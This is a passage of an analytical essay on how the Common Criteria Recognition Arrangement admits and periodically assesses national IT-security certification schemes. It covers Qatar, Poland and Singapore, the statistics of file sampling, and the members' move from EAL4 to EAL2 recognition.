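The agency was already issuing certificates before other members had accepted it. The Peninsula's *NCSA awards Huawei with cybersecurity compliance certificate* (2022) described one from June 2022 as issued under the Qatari Common Criteria scheme. According to the newspaper, it validated Huawei's efforts to build a cybersecurity assurance and privacy protection system. This would be odd for a Common Criteria certificate, which applies to a product or a protection profile, and the newspaper may have confused two of the agency's programmes. Either way, other members had no duty to recognise the certificate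 at the time.

The certification bodies of India and Malaysia carried out the assessment, according to Gulf Times' *Qatar obtains cybersecurity certification from CCRA*. They concluded that the scheme met all the conditions in the arrangement and sent their report to a CCRA chair. The arrangement admitted Qatar during its first meetings of 2023, in Malaysia, and the portal announced the admission on 9 March. India had been through the same process less than ten years earlier, and the Management Committee voted to accept its scheme on 30 August 2013. Because the arrangement is run by its members, it depends on countries that have been assessed going on to assess others.

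The public account comes from the Qatari agency, whose scheme passed the assessment. Gulf Times (2023) attributed its second report, on 20 March, to a statement by the agency. Neither report gives the dates of the visit, the product whose evaluation the team reviewed or the number of non-conformities. The statement that the scheme "met all requirements" is consistent with either an immediate verdict of compliant or a conditional one followed by corrections. Under the procedure, the assessors' report goes to the two committees, and there is no provision for publishing it.

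The dates give a rough idea of which is more likely. If the ballot ran for its full 75 days and ended just before the announcement, the members received the final report around 24 December 2022, a little over seven months after Qatar announced its laboratories. Preparation, visit and report would have taken up to 72 days, leaving about 150 for the laboratories to get far enough with their evaluations and for the agency to make any corrections. Six full months of corrections would not fit in that time. Either the assessors found fairly little to correct, or the evaluations had begun well before Qatar announced the laboratories in May, or both.

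Qatar has made little use of its new status. The National Cyber Security Agency's *C003 Certification Report* (2024), on a product called BREACH+, dates from August 2024. The agency issued its *Common Criteria Certificate* (2026), number C004, to the defence company Rheinmetall Barzan Advanced Technologies on 15 January 2026, for a product that Beam Teknoloji had evaluated at EAL2. If the agency numbers its certificates in order, it had issued only about four by then, nearly three years after Qatar's admission.

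The small number doesn't mean that the assessors were wrong to approve the scheme, but certifiers need evaluations to practise on, and Qatar's seem to have had very few. Since March 2025, a Qatari certifier who started work on the day of admission has had enough years in the job to assess another country's scheme, possibly after completing only two or three certifications.

### Poland and Singapore

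In 2021, a single team of experts representing both the CCRA and the European SOGIS agreement audited NASK, the research institute that runs the Polish scheme. The team confirmed that NASK met the requirements for certification bodies, and NASK later gained issuing status under SOGIS as well. NASK doesn't name the experts' countries. Combining the two assessments makes sense when qualified assessors are scarce, because one visit serves both agreements. The applicant also prepares only one set of documents.

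Poland's admission to the CCRA took longer than the time limits suggest. Even if the audit took place at the end of 2021, more than thirteen months passed before the portal announced Poland's acceptance on 10 February 2023. Under the procedure, the steps after a visit should take no more than about ten and a half months, including the full time for corrections. Waiting for committee meetings or corrections that overran could explain the difference, but there is no way to tell without the report or the date of the visit.

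Singapore's path was faster, although it left the arrangement for about a year. According to a June 2015 announcement on the portal, Singapore's Infocomm Development Authority was leaving because it couldn't resource the work at a level it considered satisfactory. Singapore rejoined in June 2016, in the same announcement as Qatar, and the other members accepted its scheme in January 2019. Computer Weekly dated its consuming membership from 2005 and left out the gap.

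If the two-year waiting period restarted when Singapore rejoined, Singapore could not have applied before about the end of June 2018. It was accepted 197 days later. Under the present time limits, an assessment without corrections takes up to 147 days from the start of preparation, which would have left 50 days for the application and for the subcommittee to meet, a tight but possible schedule. The Management Committee may have counted the earlier years of membership, or the version of the procedure in force at the time may have allowed a quicker route.

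No published account seems to name Singapore's assessors, but the country's choice of laboratory resembles Qatar's. T-Systems, a German company with evaluation laboratories in Germany, set up a new one in Singapore and trained local graduates to work there. The parent company's experience probably reassured the other members, but the newly trained evaluators would have needed close supervision from certifiers who were also new to the job.

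## Periodic assessment of admitted schemes

A scheme that passes shadow certification can go on issuing recognised certificates for years, but its quality may decline as experienced certifiers retire or governments reorganise their agencies. Article 6 of the arrangement therefore provides for repeat assessments, officially called Voluntary Periodic Assessment (VPA), and Annex D outlines how they work.

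The details are in a separate CCRA procedure, number 2005-06-21. Version 2.7 dates from November 2020, when the members also revised the procedure for shadow certification, and was probably still current five years later. Sweden's certification body, CSEC, is part of the country's defence procurement agency. Its October 2025 guide, *302 CCRA-certificate approval*, refers to the procedure by the same number and treats an update to cover private certifiers as future work.

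### Five days with finished work

The assessors use much the same checklist and verdicts as in shadow certification, but they stay for at most five working days instead of two weeks. They interview at least four certifiers, inspect a personnel file and trace certification records from start to finish. They also review at least two products that the scheme has certified and check what it has done about the findings of earlier assessments.

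An admitted scheme's certified products give assessors evidence that a new applicant can't offer. An applicant nominates evaluations knowing that foreign experts will read the files. An admitted scheme may have issued the certificates under review years before the visit was scheduled, so its certifiers are less likely to have taken special care over them. They could still tidy the files before the visit, but they would struggle to invent a convincing exchange with a laboratory so long afterwards.

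The assessors can also tell more easily if the two products were chosen to make the scheme look good, because the scheme's recent certificates are on the portal's public register. They can compare the two products with everything else on the list, and would notice if both were simple devices from the same laboratory.

An assessor traces a record by following one certification from the developer's application to the published certificate. For a firewall, the assessor might find the note that assigned a certifier, then check that person's personnel file for suitable training. The assessor would next read the certifier's comments on the test reports, the laboratory's answers and the decision to issue the certificate. If the certificate predates the answer to a serious comment, the assessor can ask about it in the interviews.

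Interviewing four certifiers makes it harder for a large certification body to rely on one impressive colleague to represent everyone. A small scheme may have only four staff in total.

By following up earlier findings, assessors can check whether corrections have lasted. For example, a scheme may have satisfied its first assessors by writing a procedure for withdrawing certificates. The second team, which may arrive several years later, can look for cases in which staff applied the procedure, or should have applied it but didn't.

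Two products are still a small sample. If a scheme has issued many certificates and its certifiers oversaw one evaluation in ten badly, assessors who choose two at random have about a 19% chance of picking at least one of the bad ones. If the certifiers oversaw half badly, the chance rises to 75%. The product review can therefore expose a scheme that does poor work most of the time, but it will usually miss occasional lapses. The odds are better in a very small scheme such as Qatar's, where two products would have been about half of its output by January 2026.

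### Consent and its withdrawal

An authorising member accepts in general that others will assess its certification body, but its government must consent to each assessment in writing and can withdraw that consent partway through.

This is consistent with an arrangement that has no legal force, and it probably made joining easier for some agencies. Spain's intelligence service and the US Department of Defense, for instance, would not find it easy to give foreign officials irrevocable access to certifiers and files.

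Members do not seem to treat the assessments as optional, although the official name suggests they are. According to CSEC, an authorising member "will be assessed regularly", and its guide doesn't mention declining. The procedure on the Common Criteria Portal is likewise for members "scheduled to undergo their periodic assessment". A government that refused would have to explain itself to the countries whose recognition its vendors need. This pressure is probably strongest on schemes with many exporting customers, since a scheme that issues one certificate a year has much less to lose.

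A scheme's ability to withdraw partway through an assessment is a bigger weakness than its right to refuse one at the start. By the third day of a visit, the hosts have a fair idea of what the assessors have found. If they end the assessment then, the assessors may never reach a verdict, and the committees would have no completed report to act on. The other members would know that the scheme had stopped the assessment, and many would suspect serious problems. But they couldn't easily tell whether the scheme was hiding incompetent certifiers or had a genuine reason, such as a request for a file that involved classified work.

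The government holds the right to consent, even where private companies do the certifying. CSEC tells the commercial certification bodies it licenses that they will need to take part in Sweden's periodic assessment. A company that refused would presumably risk its licence, whereas the Swedish government could cancel the whole assessment and remain a member.

### Two rules about five years

The arrangement allows at most five years between assessments of a scheme, but the procedure allows no more than one assessment every five years. If both rules are taken literally, each assessment must take place exactly five years after the last.

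The arrangement should take priority, since governments signed it and the Common Criteria Portal presents the procedures as supplements to it. The procedure was probably meant to spare schemes frequent visits, and its conflict with the arrangement was probably an oversight. Members could partly reconcile the rules by assessing each scheme once in every five-year round, at a time that suits both sides. But with rounds of 2021–2025 and 2026–2030, a scheme could be visited in January 2021 and not again until December 2030, almost ten years later.

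The table applies the arrangement's rule to the four newest schemes. It assumes that the five years start when the other members accept a scheme, and that each assessment takes place as late as the rule allows.

| Scheme | Accepted | Deadlines already past | Next deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | August 2013 | August 2018, August 2023 | August 2028 |
| Singapore | January 2019 | January 2024 | January 2029 |
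| Poland | February 2023 | none | February 2028 |
| Qatar | March 2023 | none | March 2028 |

The procedure's rule could cause harm when a scheme changes soon after an assessment. If half the certifiers resigned a year later, other members would have good reason to bring the next visit forward, but they would have to wait four more years or agree to set the rule aside.

Sweden is making a large change of this kind. Under new EU rules, private bodies are taking over the certification work that CSEC used to do, and CSEC licenses and oversees them. A new applicant with this structure would have to pass shadow certification. CSEC reasons that it is subject only to the periodic assessment because the other members have already approved it. If Sweden's last assessment took place shortly before the change, foreign assessors might not examine the new system for almost five years.

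### Thirty-six places to fill

The members have to assess each of the 18 schemes once every five years, or 3.6 schemes a year on average. Each team needs at least two assessors, so the members have to fill at least 36 places in a five-year cycle, or two for each authorising member.

If members sent teams of the minimum size and each of the 36 assessors spent five days at a foreign certification body, the time on site would total 180 working days per cycle, or about 36 a year. That is ten days per cycle for each authorising member. Preparation and report writing add to this, but the total is still small for an agency that employs full-time certifiers. It is also very little scrutiny for a system on which 36 governments rely.

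The formal obligation does not meet even this modest need. Each authorising member has to lead or co-lead only one assessment. If all 18 members did only that in a cycle, they would fill half of the 36 places, and the rest would depend on members doing more than they have to. Every assessment would have a leader but no second assessor if members led alone, and nine schemes would have a complete team and the other nine nobody if members co-led in pairs.

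Larger schemes could easily supply the extra assessors. But if most of them came from a few countries, those countries' way of overseeing laboratories would probably become the standard for judging every other scheme. This might make schemes more consistent, but assessors would be unlikely to report a bad practice that those countries shared.

Shadow certifications draw on the same group of people. At the current minimum team size, the three schemes accepted between January 2019 and March 2023 would have needed six more assessors. The pandemic disrupted travel during that period. If assessors had been unable to travel for two years and had not worked remotely, about seven periodic assessments would have fallen behind schedule. Catching up within the following two years would have doubled the normal workload.

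Commercial certification bodies are likely to make some assessments larger. CSEC writes that a periodic assessment may include a review of at least one certificate from each commercial body, interviews with its certifiers and a visit to its premises. In a country with four such bodies, that would mean reviewing at least four certificates and visiting four sites, as well as examining how the government agency oversees the bodies. Two assessors probably could not do all of this properly in five days.

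The procedure was evidently written for countries with one certification body. The members have had a separate policy since 2006 for countries that have several certifiers or commercial ones, but the Common Criteria Portal presents it as a policy for countries that plan to apply for authorising status. For admitted schemes, CSEC suggests that an updated procedure could cover every certifier or a sample that the assessors recommend. Sampling would keep the workload manageable, but unless the members rotated the sample, a commercial certifier could issue recognised certificates for ten years or more without a visit from foreign assessors.

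### After a bad result

A scheme that receives a bad result has six months to respond. The Executive Subcommittee then reviews the case, and Management Committee members have 75 days to comment. The final decision requires unanimous consent.

The two fixed periods add up to about 258 days, or eight and a half months. Writing the report and waiting for a committee meeting take extra time. Unless its government suspends the work, the scheme can presumably keep issuing recognised certificates throughout, since it stays an authorising member until the members decide otherwise or it withdraws. If a scheme lost its best certifiers the week after an assessment, it could keep issuing certificates for about five years and eight months before the members reached a decision, even if the next assessment took place on time.

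Most bad results probably never lead to a decision against the scheme. Six months is long enough to complete missing records, write a procedure or arrange training, and the scheme has a strong incentive to do so. The members are likely to face a hard decision only if the scheme disputes the findings or can't fix the problem. A shortage of competent certifiers would be the most serious example, because a government can't train experienced people in that time.

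The assessed country also sits on the Management Committee, so on the ordinary meaning of unanimity it could block a decision that its own scheme had failed. Any other member could block that decision too, whereas at admission the same rule lets any member keep a doubtful scheme out.

A less likely reading, it seems, is that members must agree unanimously that a scheme still complies, so that one objection would end its status. This would let any government remove a rival's scheme for commercial or diplomatic reasons. It would also leave little use for Article 11, which lets a dissatisfied member refuse certificates on its own, because that member could remove the scheme outright.

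It would help if the members expected a country to abstain when they discuss its own assessment, but one friendly government could still block the decision. Excluding the assessed country and requiring a large majority of the rest would work better. Changing the text of the arrangement to do this would need unanimous agreement, including from any member worried about its next assessment.

### Refusing certificates under Article 11

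If one country blocks the decision, each of the others can still refuse the scheme's certificates under Article 11. For example, a government that has lost confidence in a foreign scheme can require a new evaluation before it buys a firewall certified by that scheme. The scheme keeps its formal status, and other members continue to recognise its certificates unless they also refuse them.

The effect of a refusal depends heavily on which member refuses. If the United States stopped accepting a scheme's certificates, vendors that sell to American agencies would soon have their products certified under one of the many other schemes. If a small consuming member refused, few vendors would notice. To match the effect of a formal removal, the other 35 members would each have to refuse separately.

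Article 11 also suits a dispute about one certificate better than a failed assessment. If Germany believes a foreign laboratory missed an obvious flaw in a smart card, it can identify the certificate and explain what went wrong. An assessment covers the whole certification body, and its findings may concern staff training or poor records without showing that any particular product is unsafe. A member could presumably argue that such findings cast doubt on everything the scheme has certified since its last good assessment. The scheme's government would reply that nobody had found a fault in the products, and the committee might not be able to settle the matter.

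The assessors' report would be valuable even if the assessed country blocked the formal decision. Members need to see the findings to comment on them, and by then other governments can judge for themselves whether to keep relying on the scheme. The findings matter most to consuming members, which would struggle to build a case from published certificates alone. Ending an assessment midway is more damaging than vetoing its result, because it can prevent the report from being written.

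A member that refuses to accept a certificate under Article 11 has to notify the committee, but the public may not find out. A bank in a third country could keep choosing the product from the portal's register without knowing that a government had stopped accepting its certificate.

### The public record

Reports of periodic assessments are normally confidential. No readily available public account seems to give the date, assessors' countries and findings of a particular assessment, although a national scheme may have mentioned one in an annual report. The CSEC guide explains what assessors may do in Sweden, but not when the country was last assessed or with what result.

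Between September 2012 and December 2025, the news page of the Common Criteria Portal carried no announcement of a periodic assessment and no report that the members had suspended or removed a scheme. It did carry news of new members, newly accepted schemes, draft protection profiles and even planned interruptions to the website. The United Kingdom and New Zealand stopped issuing certificates during this period, but both did so by choice.

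The members should have carried out at least 32 assessments between India's acceptance at the end of August 2013 and the end of 2025. Fifteen certification bodies were active throughout, counting the joint Australian and New Zealand body once. With a maximum interval of five years between assessments, each should have had at least two. Britain's body was active for the first six years and Singapore's for nearly the last seven, so each should have had at least one.

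Nobody outside the arrangement can tell from the portal whether the members carried out all 32 assessments or fell well behind. If they completed them all, foreign certifiers have examined every established scheme's work at least twice since 2013, but if they completed half, some countries may be relying on judgements more than ten years old.

Even a complete set of assessments might not have led to a removal, because schemes have time to correct their problems and most have been doing this work for many years. If each assessment had a 3% chance of ending in removal, the chance of no removals in 32 assessments would still be about 38%. The lack of any announced removal is therefore weak evidence that members are unwilling to remove a scheme, and equally weak evidence that all the schemes are good.

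A failing scheme could also leave the list without being formally removed, because its government can give up authorising status and cite cost or low demand. Nothing suggests that the UK or New Zealand was avoiding a bad result, but a country that did leave for that reason might make much the same public announcement.

The closest public example of members dealing with a country in difficulty is Singapore's departure in 2015. Singapore issued no recognised certificates at the time, so it had no scheme to assess. The Common Criteria Portal reported that elected representatives of all three CCRA committees had worked with the Singaporean agency to find an alternative before it left. Members would probably treat a struggling scheme similarly, offering help in private long before considering a vote.

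Some of this privacy is reasonable because assessors see commercial secrets and unpublished product weaknesses, and certifiers may speak more openly if their remarks stay within the arrangement. But a list of assessment dates and the countries that supplied the assessors would reveal none of this. It would let buyers check whether a scheme's last assessment was within five years, and show which members did most of the assessing.

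## What assessors see and what they take on trust

In both kinds of assessment, the assessors read the laboratory's report and the certifier's review of it. They don't check for themselves whether the firewall behaves as the laboratory described.

### The laboratory's work

The shadow team checks whether the laboratory's reports are good enough for a certifier to tell that the evaluation followed the agreed method. The CCRA doesn't require the team to redo the laboratory's tests, because accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 is supposed to cover that work, so the team could miss a test that the laboratory ran badly but reported thoroughly.

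The checklist treats the laboratory's competence in the same way. One item covers whether each laboratory has shown the certification body that it is competent in IT security evaluation. According to the note beside it, the team makes no separate check on the laboratory, and the certification body only has to describe how it reached its conclusion. The body doesn't need to train or examine individual evaluators, although the CCRA recommends this. A body with a sensible licensing policy could therefore pass this item even if it had licensed a weak laboratory, and the team would have to notice the weakness later from the reports.

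The team may never enter a laboratory. If a laboratory can't or won't admit foreign visitors, the scheme tries to hold the meeting between evaluators and certifiers on its own premises so that the team can watch. The assessors then hear the evaluators explain their work but don't see them do it.

In periodic assessments, assessors take even more on trust. They may assume that the laboratories operate correctly if the scheme follows adequate procedures, and they need no evaluation evidence beyond the Security Target and the reports. They can finish reviewing a firewall's certification without opening the design documents or test records that the developer gave the laboratory. A shadow team can see every document that the scheme used in its oversight, but these don't include the raw test logs if the certifier never asked for them.

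Suppose an evaluator wants to confirm that a firewall drops forbidden traffic, but plugs the test machine into the wrong port. No traffic reaches the firewall, none comes out the other side, and the evaluator records a pass. The certifier reads a report describing the right test and the expected result, and has no reason to comment. Two years later, foreign assessors read the same report and agree that it called for no comment. Both judgments are reasonable given the paperwork, but the test result is wrong. A certifier who had watched the test might have noticed the mistake, but the assessors could not have, because they saw only the report.

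Most of this restraint follows from the arrangement's aim of sparing governments repeat evaluations. Still, rerunning one or two tests from an evaluation would take little work, and neither procedure requires it.

Relying on accreditation is harder to defend. Peer assessment is supposed to give other governments something better than a country's word about its own scheme. Wherever the team accepts a domestic accreditation of the laboratories or the certification body as evidence, those governments are still relying partly on that country's word.

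### Keeping the vendor's secrets

A technical report on a firewall may describe attacks that nearly worked, and the assessors who ask to read it work for foreign governments, some in defence or intelligence agencies. Vendors have reason to worry about this, so the members have adopted several safeguards.

The scheme's contact person arranges non-disclosure agreements with the team before the visit. These are probably easier to enforce than the arrangement itself, which has no legal force. The vendor must also consent before assessors see its confidential material. Papers marked "RA in Confidence" (RA stands for the recognition arrangement) should stay among the members.

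The host scheme can give assessors sanitised copies of sensitive documents, and it decides what counts as sensitive, even in a document that may show its own mistakes. The shadow procedure doesn't specify what such a copy has to keep. The regulation for EUCC, the European Union's own Common Criteria scheme, does set requirements for the sanitised Security Targets that go to the public (European Union, 2025). A developer may cut proprietary details of the design, but must keep the security objectives, all the security requirements, and whatever readers need to know about threats and assumptions to understand the scope. The certification body then has to make sure that the shortened version agrees with the full one. A similar list for the copies that assessors receive would make it harder for the host to remove something merely because it was embarrassing.

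Some certification bodies work in secure zones that not every foreign visitor may enter. Under the CCRA, hosts and teams should avoid having some participants do assessment work inside a zone while others wait outside. This keeps one assessor from having to take a colleague's word for what is in the files. But the rule also covers observers, so it could reduce what everyone sees. If the host won't clear an observer from one country, the whole team may have to work in a meeting room outside the zone with whatever the staff bring them.

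The assessors also check how the certification body itself protects secrets, including in its agreements with laboratories. They ask to see complaints, which is sensible, but vendors can only complain about leaks they have discovered.

### Who chooses the sample

The scheme being assessed helps choose almost everything the assessors examine. An applicant nominates the evaluations from which the shadow team's sample comes. In a periodic assessment, the team and the scheme agree on which certified products to review, and the team picks its interviewees from a pool of certifiers that the certification body offers.

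The pool of certifiers is the easiest part to manipulate. Suppose a body has ten certifiers, one of whom is clearly not up to the job. If all ten are in the pool and the team picks four at random, it has a 40% chance of picking the weak one. If the body offers only eight names, explaining that one certifier is on leave and another is busy, and the weak one is among those two, the chance is zero, even if the explanation is true. The team can partly guard against this by comparing the pool with the body's quality manual, which has to give the names, qualifications and duties of its certification staff, and asking about anyone missing. Certification records should also show who handled each product.

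Requiring vendor consent can skew the sample even if the scheme acts in good faith. A vendor whose evaluation went badly has more reason to refuse foreign assessors than one whose evaluation went well. Certification bodies could address this by asking every vendor for consent in the original contract, before anyone knows how the evaluation will go.

Under EUCC, the EU's scheme, the assessed certification body also submits the list of candidate products, but it has less choice over what to include. The products must cover the full technical scope of its authorisation. If the assessment concerns one of two specialised fields (smart cards and similar devices, or hardware devices with security boxes), the list must include at least one product for each field and each laboratory concerned. A body that uses three smart-card laboratories therefore can't leave out the weakest, although it can still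 put forward that laboratory's best work.

In a periodic assessment, the simplest remedy would be for the team to draw two certificates at random from the portal's register and replace one only for a stated reason. A random draw would not help much with a new applicant, which has too few evaluations.

### How much two files can reveal

Even if the files were drawn at random, two would be a small sample. If a share *p* of a scheme's certifications contain a serious flaw, two randomly chosen files are both sound with probability (1 − *p*)². The chance that at least one is flawed is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)², which is 19% at *p* = 0.1.

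With *n* files, the chance of including at least one flawed file is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Solving for *n* gives the number of files needed for a 95% chance.

| Share of certifications flawed | Chance that two files include one | Files needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 59 |
| 10% | 19% | 29 |
| 20% | 36% | 14 |
| 30% | 51% | 9 |
| 50% | 75% | 5 |

At two files per visit and one visit every five years, a team would read its 29th file on the fifteenth visit, 70 years after the first, when everyone who handled the early files would have left. A clean result from a single visit is weak evidence, because from two sound files the team can rule out, with 95% confidence, only that more than about 78% of the scheme's certifications are flawed.

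These figures assume a large pool of certificates, a random draw, and assessors who recognise every flaw in the files they read. The size of the pool makes little difference to a two-file review. If a small scheme has issued 20 certificates and two are flawed, a two-file review has a 19.5% chance of including at least one flawed certificate. To raise that chance to 95%, the team would need to read 16 of the 20 files.

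The other two assumptions matter more. If the assessors recognise only half of the flaws they come across, the 19% falls to just under 10%, and it falls further if the host steers them away from its bad files. But assessors can also do better than chance. An experienced certifier, for example, would look for a laboratory's first evaluation of an unfamiliar product, because mistakes are more likely there.

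A defender of the system would object that the team is testing whether an organisation has sound procedures and competent people, not inspecting a batch of products, and that faults in either tend to recur. If a body's certifiers habitually accept whatever a laboratory tells them, nearly every file will contain an answer they should have challenged. For that fault, *p* is close to 1, so the first file will probably reveal it.

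This reply works for faults that run through a whole certification body, which are also the ones that should worry other governments most. It works less well for one person's faults. If a weak certifier handles a tenth of the work and gets all of it wrong, the chance of drawing one of that person's files is again 19%, although the interviews may help. The reply doesn't work for isolated slips by people who are usually careful, because those slips follow no pattern.

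The members could learn more by pooling their results. With 18 schemes and two products each, assessors should read at least 36 files in a five-year cycle. If a tenth of each scheme's certifications were flawed, those files would include 3.6 flawed ones on average, and the chance of seeing at least one would be about 98%. A running count of files read and flaws found would reveal little about any one scheme, but over a few cycles it would give the members a rough error rate for the whole arrangement. They could keep this count without naming a product or a country.

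### Incompetence and deceit

Peer assessment is best at finding a certification body that is trying to do the job and can't. Poor records are the easiest problem to find, because if the assessors can't work out from the files why the body accepted a test result, that is a fault whatever the true explanation. Untrained staff have gaps in their personnel files and struggle in interviews to explain to an experienced foreign certifier why they let something pass. Weak oversight shows up in review comments that correct the laboratory's formatting but not its reasoning.

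All of these people give themselves away because they don't know what an expert will notice, but a competent certifier who wants to favour a product does. Suppose a senior official tells the certifier that the government would like a domestic firm's firewall to pass quickly. The certifier can raise a dozen reasonable questions about minor points, accept reasonable answers and never ask about the one function that everybody suspects is weak. The file would contain a lively exchange and a clear decision. An assessor would have to spot the missing question, which is hard because with a large product some questions always go unasked.

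Such a certifier may also have served as an assessor. An experienced scheme probably employs people who have applied the checklist abroad and so know which papers a visiting team reads first.

The checklist covers impartiality, but mainly the commercial kind. The certification body must guard against influence by anyone with a financial interest in the result, describe its sources of funding, and administer its procedures without discrimination. A certification body with a laboratory's owner on its board would probably fail this test. But an intelligence service that wanted a product certified despite knowing of a flaw in it might have no financial interest, and its request wouldn't appear in the accounts. The rule against discrimination would forbid such a favour, but assessors could apply the rule only if they found out about the request.

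Deceit of this kind is somewhat risky for the people involved. The laboratory's evaluators may have to keep quiet as well as the certifier, and a competitor who was treated much more harshly might complain. Assessors who compared a domestic vendor's file with a foreign one could notice that the certifiers had been far tougher on the foreign vendor. With only two files, though, the host could plausibly answer that the foreign product was worse.

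The most direct way to catch a laboratory's error or a deliberate favour is to have someone outside the scheme retest the product. Most certified products are on sale, so this can be done without the scheme's help. A foreign government that doubted a firewall's certificate could buy the firewall and have its own laboratory attack the function in question, and the quality of the certifier's paperwork would not affect the result.

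## Whether the checks make certificates comparable

Two certificates are comparable if each scheme would have reached the other's verdict on the same product and the same claims. Honest, well-run certification bodies can still reach different verdicts, because certifiers in one country may accept an answer that certifiers in another would have sent back. Peer assessors judge each body separately against the arrangement's requirements. They don't compare two schemes' verdicts on one product, so evidence about comparability has to come from elsewhere.

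### One product under two schemes

The most direct test would be to send the same product and Security Target to laboratories in two countries and compare their findings. No published study appears to have done this. Vendors sometimes have a product certified twice, and Cisco obtained American and Dutch certificates for the same firewall software. But those two evaluations followed different requirements, and the detailed reports are confidential.

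Members could run the test themselves by planting a few flaws in a small product, sending it to one laboratory in each of the 18 schemes, and seeing which flaws the laboratories found and which gaps the certifiers noticed. This would cost far more than reading two files, but it would show fairly directly whether a verdict depends on the country. According to *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, American laboratories already have to take part in proficiency testing to gain accreditation. In these tests, a laboratory shows its skill on a task that someone else has set.

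A cheaper method is to count the flaws that ordinary evaluations uncover. Officials of the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the American scheme, told GAO that evaluators found software flaws in nearly every product and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. One laboratory reported faulty documentation in all 90 products it had evaluated. If every scheme reported such figures, members could ask why firewalls evaluated in one country needed three fixes and similar ones elsewhere needed none. The count would miss some flaws, since a vendor can drop a flawed feature from the evaluation instead of repairing it.

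NIAP hadn't collected these figures systematically, and its officials blamed non-disclosure agreements between laboratories and vendors. GAO concluded that nobody had measured how effective the scheme was, and recommended that NIAP consider gathering and reporting summary numbers. The Department of Defense agreed and said NIAP was already looking for suitable measures. Twenty years later, no such comparison between schemes seems to be public.

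### Why recognition fell from EAL4 to EAL2

The members' decisions are indirect evidence of how far they trusted each other's work. Evaluators study a product's internal design and at least some of its source code at EAL4, but see much less at EAL2. An EAL4 evaluation therefore depends more on the evaluator's judgement, which leaves more room for two countries to differ.

The Management Committee agreed on the change in Paris on 17 September 2012, two years before the present text took effect. According to a CCRA announcement (2012), all members accepted that collaborative Protection Profiles would help produce "repeatable, comparable, effective evaluation results", but two unnamed nations objected to limiting all other certificates to EAL2.

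The first aim in the CCRA's *Vision Statement* was to use standard requirements for each type of product to make ordinary commercial products more secure without greatly affecting their price or availability. The Japanese edition, the CCRA's *ビジョンステートメント*, adds that recognition should rest on the common level that cPPs can achieve. A vendor should write its own Security Target only where no suitable cPP exists.

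Members would have had little reason to look for a new way to make certificates comparable if they had been satisfied that their EAL4 certificates already were. Peer assessment was well established by then, since the CCRA procedure for shadow certification has a document number from July 2004 and the one for periodic assessment dates from 2005. Members could have responded by assessing each other more closely, but they chose to leave evaluators less to decide.

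Gerald Krummeck, who headed the German laboratory of the evaluation company atsec, concluded in atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) that some nations had apparently decided they could not trust others' certificates up to the levels they used to accept. He named no country and didn't claim to have heard this from the committee. His company also had a commercial interest in the higher levels.

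His colleague Helmut Kurth argued in atsec's *One year after the Vision Statement* (2013) that the arrangement had never specified how technically competent schemes and laboratories must be, and that its procedures for overseeing them were too undeveloped to ensure comparable results. The shadow certification checklist gives his point some support, since even the 2020 version has little on the competence of certification staff.

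Kurth also described how much two schemes could differ. While he was helping to write a protection profile for operating systems, the participants discussed whether an evaluator of an open-source product could look at its source code. One scheme's first reaction was that this would destroy comparability. Certifiers elsewhere might well think an evaluator negligent for not reading code that any attacker can download. Schemes with either view could pass a peer assessment, because the assessors apply each scheme's own principles of certification.

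Another explanation is the type of product. Slides from CARDIS (2012), a smart-card research conference, suggest that EAL4 may not mean quite the same for a smart card as for a larger product. They describe a "retreat to EAL2" for most product types, with smart cards and payment terminals as exceptions. An operating system has far more code than a card, so evaluators given the same budget would examine a much smaller part of it. Two EAL4 certificates would then be hard to compare even if the same scheme had issued both.

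The American scheme's reasons for abandoning the assurance levels mostly concerned vendors and delays at home. In September 2007, NIAP still favoured the higher levels, and announced that in the coming fiscal year it would accept products that met a US government protection profile or claimed EAL4 or above. It later dropped the levels. Forum Systems' *EAL Certification is Dead*, a vendor's account, dates the change to October 2009 and attributes it to vendors who had only a small part of a product evaluated and then advertised a high level. Another vendor's account, Black Box's *NIAP certification vs EAL certification for security testing*, gives 2013 as the year NIAP stopped accepting evaluations based on EALs. The transition may have started in 2009 and ended in 2013.

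NIAP (2023) tells vendors in a brochure that evaluation against protection profiles is more predictable, faster and cheaper. Delay had been a problem for buyers. Of 18 federal agencies that told GAO they had bought evaluated products, ten complained that the products on the list weren't the current versions. None of these reasons implies a poor opinion of foreign schemes, since a vendor can have too little of its product evaluated, or wait too long for a certificate, even when the certification body is competent.

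Members had probably lost some confidence that higher-level evaluations meant the same thing everywhere, though cost and delay alone might have caused the change. No public evidence shows that they had found a particular scheme incompetent. If they had, a general limit would have been convenient, because it would have let them stop relying on that scheme's EAL4 certificates without naming the scheme or needing its government's consent to a finding against it.

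### The case for the higher levels

Krummeck compared evaluators to doctors and judges. A doctor must be able to recognise diseases that are not on a list, and an evaluator needs similar judgement because no list covers every difference between two firewalls. He accepted that two judges might reach different verdicts on the same case, provided that each gave reasons a higher court could check. By this standard, certificates are comparable if a foreign expert can follow the reasoning behind them and find it sound. Peer assessors try to do this when they read a certifier's files, so his argument for the higher levels also supports better peer assessment.

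A reader replied that Krummeck had ignored the reason for the change, which was that evaluations took so long that some vendors had stopped selling the product by the time it was certified. The reader added that the new approach did not change vulnerability analysis, the search for ways to break the product, and that some subjectivity was acceptable there.

Governments that want more than EAL2 for a product without a cPP also lose the benefit of sharing evaluation costs. When many countries recognise a certificate, the vendor can spread these costs over a large market. If an evaluation falls outside the arrangement, the customer who demands it pays the full cost, as atsec (2012) pointed out before the new text took effect.

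Eurosmart (2019), which represents the smart-card industry, argued that the time and money spent on an evaluation should depend on the risk, and that the Common Criteria, together with the CCRA and the European SOGIS agreement, were flexible enough to allow this. Its members have a lot at stake because smart cards account for 32% of all certificates, and 97% of smart-card certificates are at EAL4 or higher, according to *Chain of trust* (2024), a study of how certificates refer to one another.

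The industry's experience suggests that a smaller group of countries can share a standard at higher levels, especially for one type of product, but their rules still differ. *Chain of trust* reports that some certification bodies, including the German and Dutch ones, require a fresh evaluation every 18 months for the oldest certificate in a chain, such as the certificate for the chip inside a card. Two cards certified at the same level may therefore rely on chip evaluations of very different ages.

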